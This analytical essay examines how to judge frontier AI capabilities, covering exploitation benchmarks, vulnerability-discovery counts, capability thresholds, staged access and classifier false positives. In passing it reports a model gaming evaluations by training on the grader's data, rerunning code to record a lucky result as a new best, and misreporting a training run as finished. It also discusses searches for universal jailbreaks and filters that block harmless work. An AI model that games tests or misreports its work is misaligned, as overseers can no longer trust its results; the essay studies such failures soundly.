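The two models are nearly tied if we count every successful attack, whichever flaw it used, as a criminal would. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and Wang and colleagues consider success there an especially important sign of advanced ability. But Mythos Preview succeeded more than twice as often with the usual defences on, which is closer to real conditions.

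The test conditions also differed. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. One AI judge checked its attacks, while two checked GPT-5.5's and people settled their disagreements. In a check against human experts, the judge used for Mythos Preview wrongly accepted 2 of 28 attacks that had used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, and it would still have a clear lead.

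The time limit may have favoured Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues later gave Mythos Preview six hours per task and its number of successes kept rising, but they didn't run GPT-5.5 for that long. They also don't report what Mythos Preview's attempts cost. *How good is Mythos?* notes that GPT-5.5 is 4 to 5 times cheaper per token, so a buyer might get several attempts with it for the price of one with Mythos Preview.

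*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) found a much larger gap. It tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with all the usual defences on. Its scale has 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it on one, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool as the harness.

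This scale also helps explain the earlier tie. CyberGym gives full credit for crashing a program, which is a fairly low step on Lee and Brumley's scale. Two models that can both do this will get similar scores even if one can go much further than the other.

Many of the software flaws in Wang and colleagues' test come from CyberGym, and the test, like Lee and Brumley's, includes recent flaws in V8. Anthropic supported the development of both new tests. They aren't fully independent, but they are strong evidence that the April version of Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at attacking well-defended software when someone had already pointed out the flaw.

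### More flaws, and more people looking for them

Finding a flaw that might matter in a large program is a different skill from exploiting a known flaw to take control of the computer. An attacker needs both skills, but a company protecting its own software mainly needs to find flaws and fix them.

According to Epoch AI, no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code existed in June. The closest was a private Anthropic test that also involves some exploiting of flaws. Mythos Preview crashed the software in 76.7% of the test's tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, but Epoch AI gives no result for GPT-5.5.

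Epoch AI therefore looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, were publishing. The number was 2.4 times its 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for partners, included up to $100 million in free usage, so people were also searching much harder. We don't know how much harder, but we can see what different increases would imply for the yield:

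| Search effort compared with 2025 | Implied yield, April | Implied yield, May |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.4 times | 3.6 times |
| Doubled | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Tripled | 0.8 times | 1.2 times |

If effort had tripled, the yield would have fallen in April and risen only 1.2-fold in May. This may underrate the models, because people find the easiest flaws first, so tripling the effort usually finds fewer than three times as many. If tripling the effort would only have doubled the number of flaws found, May's yield would have risen about 1.8-fold.

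The timing is also unclear, because the counts use the date when an organisation published a flaw. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview to find flaws before the announcement, while some discoveries from April and May would not have been public until months later. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also counts the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by all reporting organisations, not just the notable ones. That count rose from about 1,630 a month in 2025 to about 2,930 in March 2026, the month before the announcement, then fell to about 2,560 in April.

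The counts kept rising long after the spring. The 21 organisations published about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities in June and 2,500 in July, according to Epoch AI (2026). It considers it almost certain that flaws had become easier to find. Across all organisations, the total was nearly 8,000 in November. By then, many other models were available and more people had become interested in finding bugs.

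The surge in published flaws is good evidence that AI had changed the search for vulnerabilities, but it hardly helps us compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. OpenAI started its own partner programme on 7 May, so its models may have contributed to the surge. We would expect a surge whether Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 or only about as good, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Partner reports have similar limits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison is fairly specific, but it doesn't include GPT-5.5, and Anthropic doesn't say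 whether Mozilla spent the same time and money in both cases.

The partners all had free access through the same programme, and Anthropic chose which results to quote, so their reports shouldn't count as 50 independent signals. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it credited leading models in general, including OpenAI's.

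### One flaw in curl

The best-known sceptical report came from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he writes that someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code and sent him the results in May. The results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug.

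Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mostly marketing, though he said the model might do better on other software. Curl was an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Epoch AI thinks the result suggests that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws and had found whatever Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

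The May scan probably missed many vulnerabilities. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced an October release that fixed 22, including the first of high severity since 2023. By November, the project had confirmed 81 that year, and it is unlikely that most of them entered the code after May. But the later reports came from many people using many tools, while the May result came from one scan.

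The curl result is therefore modest evidence against a huge leap in finding flaws, at least in code that experts and other AI tools have already searched. It isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 was as good, because nobody ran the same search of the same code with both models on the same budget.

It also shows how much the results depend on who judges the findings. When security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had reported as serious in other free software, they judged 90.6% real and 62.4% serious. In November, Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of them pointed to real problems, but that the team counted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. A company could therefore report a success rate of 91% by counting every real problem, or 11% by using curl's definition. The curl team had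 recently become stricter about what counts, and Anthropic apparently hasn't said which model the service uses.

Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at spotting flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even some small models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out is much easier than searching a whole program for it. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tests models with a common harness on six vulnerabilities linked to Mythos Preview. Six are too few to measure a gap between two models of similar ability, and flaws chosen because one model found them will favour that model.

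Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in this area may be that it produces fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. Its skill at exploitation helps because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. This could save a lot of work even if the model finds no more flaws than other models. Suppose two models each find 100 real flaws, but one reports 110 problems and the other 400. If each report takes an hour to check, the first model saves 290 hours.

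### Comparable numbers, hands-on use or harder tests

The reason to rely only on comparable numbers is that nearly all other evidence about a new model comes from people who chose what to report. *How good is Mythos?* found a tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which was reasonable for the early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI agrees that version was very close to GPT-5.5. But in May most of the comparable numbers came from old tests or an old version of the model. Being comparable didn't make them good measures of the version that partners were using, and a wider margin of error would have reflected this better than calling the models tied.

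People who have used a model for weeks see how it copes with their own code, and they can notice things that no test measures, such as how much time they spend on false alarms. However, Mozilla and curl came away with very different impressions of the same model, which we'd expect if one project's code had been searched more thoroughly than the other's. Hands-on experience is most useful when the same people have tried both models on similar work, but few had done that with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Someone who has should get more weight than a dozen partners who tried only one model.

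Others think harder tests are the answer. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells security testing by AI agents, told Axios that Armadin's agents had beaten every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* also quotes him saying that current tests are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but AISI also expects that its simulated networks will soon stop separating the best models, because no one is defending them. It plans to add defenders and monitoring.

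Harder tests did the most to settle the argument about exploitation, but they came late. Lee and Brumley's paper is dated 15 May, more than five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by the time Epoch AI published its analysis in June, Anthropic had released a successor. Anyone who had to decide in April had only saturated tests, partner reports and Anthropic's own account.

Better evidence about finding flaws came later still, in November. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) has models search the core of Windows for flaws with a default budget of 3 million output tokens each. The models have no internet access, so they can't look up known flaws. The fixed budget deals with the problem that made the spring's vulnerability counts hard to interpret. The strongest model in the main comparison was GPT-6 Sol, which is newer than both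 models in the spring dispute. Running Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same test would show which is better at finding flaws, at least in Windows.

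## Classifying a model whose strength is uncertain

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed any of the company's capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. This was harder than choosing between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because a buyer who can't tell which is better can pick one and switch later. Developers usually define a threshold by what people could do with the model. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

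Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because that would mean letting people try to build one. Developers instead test abilities that such a model would need, such as answering expert questions or planning laboratory work.

### What a failed test rules out

A rule-out evaluation tests something that any model above the threshold should be able to do. A model that fails is below the threshold, but one that passes may be below it too, because it may lack something else that the threshold requires, just as someone who passes an airline pilot's eye test may not be able to fly.

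Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is above the threshold, and that a model above it would pass a certain test 98% of the time. What the developer learns from the test depends on how often models below the threshold pass too:

| Chance that a model below the threshold passes | Chance the new model is above, if it fails | Chance the new model is above, if it passes |
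|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 35% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 98% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row the test is saturated. Nearly every model passes, so the result doesn't change the developer's estimate at all.

### When to apply the safeguards

Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and L the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. Applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because they are needless only if the model is below the threshold. Leaving them out has an expected cost of pL. The developer should therefore apply them if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

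p > C / (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%, so a developer can think a model is probably below the threshold and still have good reason to apply the safeguards. With the first test in the table, a fail lowers the chance that the model is above the threshold to 0.3%, and the developer can do without safeguards, but a pass means they are needed. The saturated test leaves the chance at 10%, so safeguards are needed there too unless the developer has other evidence.

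Nobody knows p, C or L well. The developer can estimate some of C from its engineering costs and lost sales, but C also includes the research that the safeguards would stop legitimate users from doing. L depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how much harm they would do and how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, L is 10 times C rather than 20, and the cut-off rises to about 9%. If L is 1,000 times C, the cut-off is 0.1%. Developers have to judge p for themselves, because they have too few past cases of models crossing a threshold to calculate a frequency.

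The company also bears most of C, while most of L falls on other people. If L is 20 times C but the company counts only a tenth of L, its cut-off rises from 5% to 33%. It could then skip the safeguards on a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, even if it had estimated that chance correctly.

### Allowing for missed ability

A rule-out test works only if a dangerous model would pass it, and poor elicitation can make such a model fail. If two in five dangerous models failed the test in the first row, a model that failed would still have a 5.3% chance of being above the threshold. That is just over the cut-off, so a failed test wouldn't justify leaving out the safeguards.

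Anthropic's tests of AI research skills show how much a model can gain from a better harness. In one task, the model has to make code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up is equivalent to 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard harness, short of the 8-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental one, well past the 40-hour mark.

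Anthropic also found that a bug in these tests had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), even models that could handle a million. When it reran the tests on Opus 4.6, the results didn't change its earlier conclusions, but it acknowledged that oversights like this had put it at risk of underestimating its models.

Developers use a safety margin to allow for ability their tests miss. If a score of 50% would be worrying, and skilled users might score 15 points higher than the testers did, the developer should start to worry at 35%. To miss less in its automated biology tests, Anthropic tests several versions of a model, including one without safety training, and reports the highest score. Safeguards can also include a margin. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose cybersecurity filters that it knew would block some harmless requests, because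 the model was more capable and the filters were still imperfect.

A margin has to allow for people who work on a problem for much longer than the testers did. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with biology training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of 18, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The test left room for better scores, so this result is evidence of a limit. But only 12 people used the model, and a determined group could spend months on the problem.

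### Mythos Preview and the automation of AI research

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. The fear is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in this loop.

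Anthropic had a suite of research tasks for ruling this out. Mythos Preview reached the 4-hour and 8-hour marks wherever the tasks had them, and two of the three 40-hour marks:

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mark for 40 hours of expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code run faster | 190-fold | 399-fold | 300-fold |
| Forecasting (error) | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler (tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% |

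The model cheated in some of its runs. In one forecasting run, for example, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic threw out such runs and had people check the best scores. It concluded that the suite no longer provided any evidence that the model was below the threshold, so it had to rely on other evidence.

Anthropic asked 18 employees about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't this time. If it had questioned only the people with high estimates, any change in the numbers would almost certainly have been downward. The survey supports Anthropic's conclusion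 only weakly, partly because it was about entry-level staff, while the threshold concerns the whole research team.

Anthropic gave three detailed examples of the model failing in daily work. In the first, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some of them after asking for a fact check. It also reported that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. In the second, it gave two confident but contradictory answers to a question about Anthropic's own software, until the user told it to run a quick test. In the third, it had finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one of the lucky results as a new best.

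These are serious faults in a researcher. Anthropic says several employees had been working on such problems for months, and it doesn't expect better prompting to solve them. But Anthropic picked the examples, with Claude's help, from internal reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model fails. A model that wastes an afternoon on pointless reruns could still speed up research a great deal if it does ten useful things the same day.

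One group of outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. The model rediscovered four, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. Mythos Preview was overconfident, judged its own ideas poorly, and didn't finish the task. It had little time, so the result is a lower bound on its ability. But the problem was unusually easy to automate, because the model could quickly check whether an idea worked.

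### The bend in the trend

Anthropic's other main evidence was its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company fitted one straight line to its earlier models' scores over time and another to its later models' scores, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic put the break between the lines. A ratio of 1 would have meant a steady pace, ruling out a speed-up from AI or anything else. The ratio was well above 1, so this test couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold either. The estimate was rough because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

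Anthropic still concluded that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who made the advances behind the model, who said AI had not helped them much. This evidence could establish what caused the bend, but Anthropic did not publish the details because they would be useful to competitors. It shared more with some outside reviewers.

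It also pointed out that the trend measures past progress, so Mythos Preview did not cause the speedup in its own development. That is true, but it only means that the trend can't show how the new model would affect the pace of research, which was the more important question.

Some of Anthropic's evidence about the new model came from another staff survey, in which employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic expected a much smaller effect on overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. It calculated that productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to double the pace of progress. Staff had also made several early claims that the model had produced a major research result by itself. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the model's contributions were real, but smaller than or different from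 what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

### Can hands-on experience carry the decision?

Anthropic based its judgement mainly on its staff's heavy daily use of the model, rather than on these measurements. In that use, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer formed this view by talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic admitted that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for this view, because the model did very well at anything defined well enough to be a formal test. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

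This kind of experience is good evidence about the first half of the threshold. If the model could do the work of the company's senior researchers, the company would probably have noticed, even though most staff had been able to use it for only six weeks. Daily experience is much weaker evidence about whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Employees see their own tasks, not the whole company's progress, and the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Anthropic argued that a model could hardly double the pace without being able to replace many senior researchers. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about how research works, and six weeks of use doesn't test it.

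Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Crossing a threshold can bring extra costs and unwelcome attention, although a company may also like to appear ahead of its rivals. Anthropic published a lot of evidence against its own conclusion, which a company set on a convenient answer would probably have left out. But it didn't publish a probability, so "less confidence" could mean a drop from 99% sure to 97%, or from 95% to 80%. If more safeguards were required whenever the chance of being wrong exceeded 5%, only the second drop would call for them. Anthropic said it would respond by continuing to monitor the model's contribution to its research.

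METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any reports that the model had automated a whole field of research. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

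The people who work with a model can be right about it even when the evidence they publish doesn't prove it. Their judgment may be enough when a model is far below the threshold. As models get closer to it, small errors start to matter, and outsiders need to see the evidence for themselves.

### From "not close" to "may imminently meet"

Anthropic's next two models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were less capable than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could assume they were below the threshold too. Claude Mythos 5 was more capable, so Anthropic made a new assessment in June and again concluded that the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers. Mythos 5 was also about as far off the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, which Anthropic considered inconsistent with a feedback loop that keeps accelerating. But the threshold is a doubling of the pace, and a pace that had doubled once and then stayed steady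 might look much the same after only two months.

In August Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR saw a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

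Anthropic privately estimated that the model was almost at the threshold, but a reader of the public version would have thought it was clearly below. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

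When it assessed Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic still rated the risk as low and described the acceleration as in line with current trends. METR's tests of that model were consistent with this. In early November, METR published the assessment described earlier, which found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. That same week, in the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

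Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. As Cotra reads the July version of the policy, crossing the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must be plausibly due to AI.

Whether METR's estimate meets these conditions depends on how the threshold is defined and which baseline is used, details that few people would have considered in advance. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimated, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. That falls just short if AI itself has to double the pace, as Anthropic's April analysis assumed, but it could be enough if the total pace has to double and AI is the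 main cause. METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that part of that period was slow for Anthropic. The speed-up would be smaller if measured against the fastest earlier rate. The statistical uncertainty is larger than either of these differences. In METR's main analysis, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and the METR team was not unanimous.

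Cotra and Anthropic also disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's April estimate was about 40 times as fast. Cotra suggests roughly 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. If we assume that progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' speed, these give very different answers:

| Speed-up that staff report | Pace of progress, if doubling takes 40× | Pace of progress, if doubling takes 10× |
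|---|---|---|
| 4× (April) | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| 12× (October) | 1.6× | 2.1× |

Both assumptions put Mythos Preview below the threshold in April, which supports Anthropic's judgement at the time, but they lead to different conclusions by October. The table isn't enough to settle the argument, because the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Measuring how much overall research progress speeds up when researchers work faster would help more than another survey of how much faster they feel they work.

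Days after METR's assessment, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold did not apply. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he accepts Anthropic's judgement that the model is below its higher biology threshold. Redactions in METR's assessment prevent outsiders from resolving the dispute. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR more than METR would like.

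### Shown, or impossible to exclude

Developers have often applied safeguards against dangerous uses without deciding that a model was above the threshold. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

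Anthropic faced similar uncertainty with its 2026 models. It found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1, and applied the safeguards anyway. With Mythos 5, the uncertainty was about CB-2, a higher threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model fell short, but called this much less clear than for previous models. It therefore blocked the public version, Fable 5, from helping with advanced biology research. This matches the decision rule for a model that is probably below the threshold but has more than a 5% chance of being above it.

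OpenAI had much stronger evidence when it rated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level above "High". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, but the model could have learned about some of the benchmark's software flaws in training. OpenAI therefore also tested it on flaws from the previous three months, where it took full control of the software 39.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. During this test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it used unknown flaws to run its own code in well-defended browsers and created attacks on well-defended operating systems.

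| Model | Threshold | Had the developer shown the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Help with known types of chemical and biological weapons | No, but could not rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent | "High" in biology | No, but took precautions |
| Mythos Preview | CB-1 | No, but found it hard to be confident either way |
| Mythos 5 | CB-2 | No, and judged the model to be below |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Yes |

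The difference is partly due to the subject. A tester can safely let a model try to break into a test computer, and one working attack proves that it can. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so developers may be unable to say more than "could not rule it out" until a disaster happens, and waiting for proof would make the biology thresholds useless.

Precaution can obstruct legitimate research. If developers treat a model as dangerous whenever they can't rule out that it is, and tests keep saturating, they will eventually treat every new model as dangerous. Filters will then keep blocking biologists' legitimate work, whether or not the models would help anyone build a weapon. Developers could reduce this problem by improving the filters and by developing harder tests that weaker models fail.

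This approach is also hard to apply to research automation, because the risk comes largely from the developer's own use of the model, which customer filters don't address. Fable 5 has filters that stop customers from using it for some kinds of frontier AI development, but they are meant to avoid speeding up other companies and don't slow down Anthropic's own researchers.

### From pass or fail to an overall judgement

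Anthropic changed its policy on these decisions in February 2026. Under the previous version, it had to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular "AI Safety Level", so its model reports focused on whether each test could rule a threshold in or out. Under the new version, it still has to say which thresholds a model has crossed, but it also publishes regular risk reports, which assess the overall risk from all its models, taking their safeguards into account. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to explain how the model changes that assessment. If it already has the necessary safeguards, it may go into less detail about whether the model has crossed a threshold.

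There are good arguments for the change. When the tests are saturated, a pass-or-fail system requires an answer that the evidence can't support, and staff may spend weeks arguing over a label that wouldn't change what the company does. Two models with the same ability can also pose very different risks if one has better safeguards or is less likely to misbehave. A risk report can take all this into account, and it gives outsiders a complete argument to criticise. METR's two reviews show that such criticism can find real problems.

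The main argument against relying on an overall judgement is that it leaves more room to explain the evidence away, whereas a threshold can force a company to act when it would rather not. If the risk was "low" last time and the new model is only slightly better, it is easy to call the risk "low" again, and a company could do this ten times in a row. Mowshowitz thinks these assessments usually lead to good decisions but are ultimately "a function of vibes", and he doubts that they would catch the model that finally poses a serious risk. Thresholds don't fully prevent this either, because the company writes them and can reword them.

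A company could keep the overall judgement and still commit itself by stating in advance which results would change its mind. In the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, for example, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have been high enough to change Anthropic's judgement. If Anthropic had named one before the exercise and a later model reached it, the company would have to apply more safeguards or explain publicly why it had abandoned that threshold.

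## Limiting access while evidence comes in

If a developer can't tell before launch how dangerous its model is, it can give the model to a few people first, watch what happens and then decide whether to give more people access. This approach, called staged access, reduces the loss L in the decision rule above, because fewer people can misuse the model if it turns out to be over the threshold. Each stage can also produce evidence that wasn't available from the previous one.

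Developers seldom publish exact triggers for moving between stages, so the last two columns give reasonable ones:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Reason to move on | Reason to hold or retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model handles long, real jobs | How outsiders would misuse it | Tests and daily use suggest that vetted partners could control the risks | Staff find a dangerous ability the tests missed |
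| Vetted partners | Ability on unfamiliar systems, and value to defenders | What hostile or careless users do | Public safeguards withstand serious attacks by outside testers | A partner loses control of its access |
| General release with safeguards | How people try to get round the safeguards, and how often these stop harmless work | How well the model does what the safeguards block | The developer can reliably check who needs the blocked abilities | A bypass unlocks dangerous abilities that other models lack |
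| Wider access to the blocked abilities | Whether checks on users work at scale | Misuse that looks like ordinary work | Abuse stays rare under close monitoring | Approved users cause harm |

Withdrawing a release is practical only if the model runs on servers the developer controls. This is why OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers to study misuse and ways to detect the model's text. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

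This was weak evidence about the full model, because the public had had access only to the smaller versions. Two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so OpenAI's restriction had lost much of its effect before the company lifted it. None of the releases could be undone, because people downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

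### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. According to Anthropic, the launch partners in Project Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 further members (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

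A public release depended on whether Anthropic could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It didn't depend on the partners' evidence about finding software flaws, described earlier. This was sensible, because every new flaw the partners found strengthened the case for caution. Their results could delay a public release but hardly justify one. But "sufficient" had no numerical threshold, and outsiders couldn't check whether Anthropic had met its condition or relaxed it.

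### One model in two forms

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners. They differ in their safeguards. With Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Anthropic said at the launch that when a classifier detects one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

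Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity block. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Matching customers' access to their work limits the damage if an approved customer turns out to be untrustworthy.

The split also limits what a developer can learn from the public. Millions of people may use Fable 5, but if they ask it to break into a computer, they get Opus 4.8's answer. Their use therefore provides evidence about the safeguards and about Fable 5's ability at other tasks. Evidence about its hacking ability still has to come from partners and the developer's own tests.

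Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. A thousand hours is not much compared with public use. If one in 100,000 of 100 million users spent an hour trying, they would add another 1,000 hours. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

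### How often safeguards stop harmless work

Anthropic has published several figures on this, each of which counts something different:

| Safeguard | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| All of Fable 5's classifiers, June | Under 5% of sessions | Sessions with any trigger, harmless or not |
| Fable 5's limits on AI development, June | About 0.03% of traffic | Traffic that Anthropic expected to be affected |
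| Fable 5's biology classifier, August | About 85% fewer fallbacks | The drop since launch, in Anthropic's tests |
| Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, September | About 60% fewer interventions per session | The average drop for users of Claude Code |

None of these figures measures the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block, but nearly all the sessions in the first row were probably harmless, because few people are trying to do damage. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers catch every malicious session. If the classifiers trigger in 5% of all sessions, they stop 499 harmless or borderline sessions for each malicious one.

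The two reductions are hard to interpret without the starting rates. An 85% drop could be from 2% of sessions to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. The starting rate for biology was certainly high, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, mainly so that people could ask about things like symptoms and lab results. Professional work on viruses, toxins and drug design remained blocked.

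Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% figure as a reduction in false positives, but attributes part of it to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. A filter that permits more will intervene less often, even if it is no better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

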